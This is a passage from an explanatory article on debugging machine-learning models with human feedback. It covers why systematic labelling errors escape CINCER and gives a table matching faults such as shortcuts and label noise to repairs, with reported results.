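Random labelling mistakes are easier to find than systematic ones because they conflict with most of the data. If annotators consistently label sarcasm as positive, the model learns to do the same. CINCER then gives the next sarcastic review labelled "positive" a suspicion of zero and accepts it. Annotators who are anchored on the model's predictions are likely to make consistent mistakes of this kind. Teso and colleagues suggest that checking groups of examples together might help with such errors,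 but they didn't test this.

### Matching the repair to the fault

For some of these faults the best available argument is a calculation, because no study has compared the repairs directly.

| Fault | Repair to try first | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has seen too few examples of something, such as sarcasm | Find and label more of them | Deleting words would also remove valid evidence |
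| A shortcut, with counterexamples in the pool | Label items that carry the shortcut, and give the counterexamples extra weight | In the X-ray example, this finds ten times as many counterexamples as random sampling |
| A shortcut, with no counterexamples in the pool | Collect data elsewhere, or train on altered copies | Altered copies raised accuracy from 48% to between 82% and 85% in Teso and Kersting's test |
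| A word that is never a valid reason | Delete it | Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers improved a classifier in under 11 minutes |
| An irrelevant image region that is hard to remove | Penalise the model for using it, if accurate masks are available | Accuracy rose from 50% to 82% on Schramowski and colleagues' altered plant images |
| A shortcut with no clear location, such as blur | Collect varied images, or vary the blur artificially | A mask can't separate the blur from the valid evidence |
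| Scattered wrong labels in the training data | Relabel | CINCER found about 75% of them, compared with 50% for other methods |
| A model that can't settle on the right rule | Change the type of model | Corrections had little effect on the L2 support vector machine |
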